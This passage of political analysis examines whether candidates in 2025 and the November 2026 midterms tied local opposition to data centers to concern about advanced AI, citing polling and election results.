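Candidates had already shown in 2025 that they could win by opposing data centers. The New Republic reports that John McAuliff, a Democrat, unseated a Republican in a Virginia district that includes part of Loudoun County after tying his opponent to the industry. In Georgia, Democrats won two statewide races for the commission that regulates utilities, amid anger about power prices. Those campaigns were about local development and electricity bills.

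There is little evidence that candidates in November 2026 combined opposition to data centers with concern about advanced AI. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* asserts that opposition to data centers had a "huge impact" on the midterms, and voters rejected data centers in nearly every local measure. But the measures whose terms reporters described dealt with zoning, size and voter approval, not AI models. Promising a new moratorium didn't stop Gina Hinojosa from winning in Texas, but her win doesn't show that the promise was why she won or that her voters were thinking about superintelligence.

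Sanders is the clearest example of a politician who has joined opposition to data centers with AI safety, and he wasn't on the ballot. Other candidates may have had no need to follow him. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), majorities held both of those views in October. A candidate who attacked data centers over power bills could therefore expect to attract many voters who disliked AI, without mentioning AI's most serious dangers.
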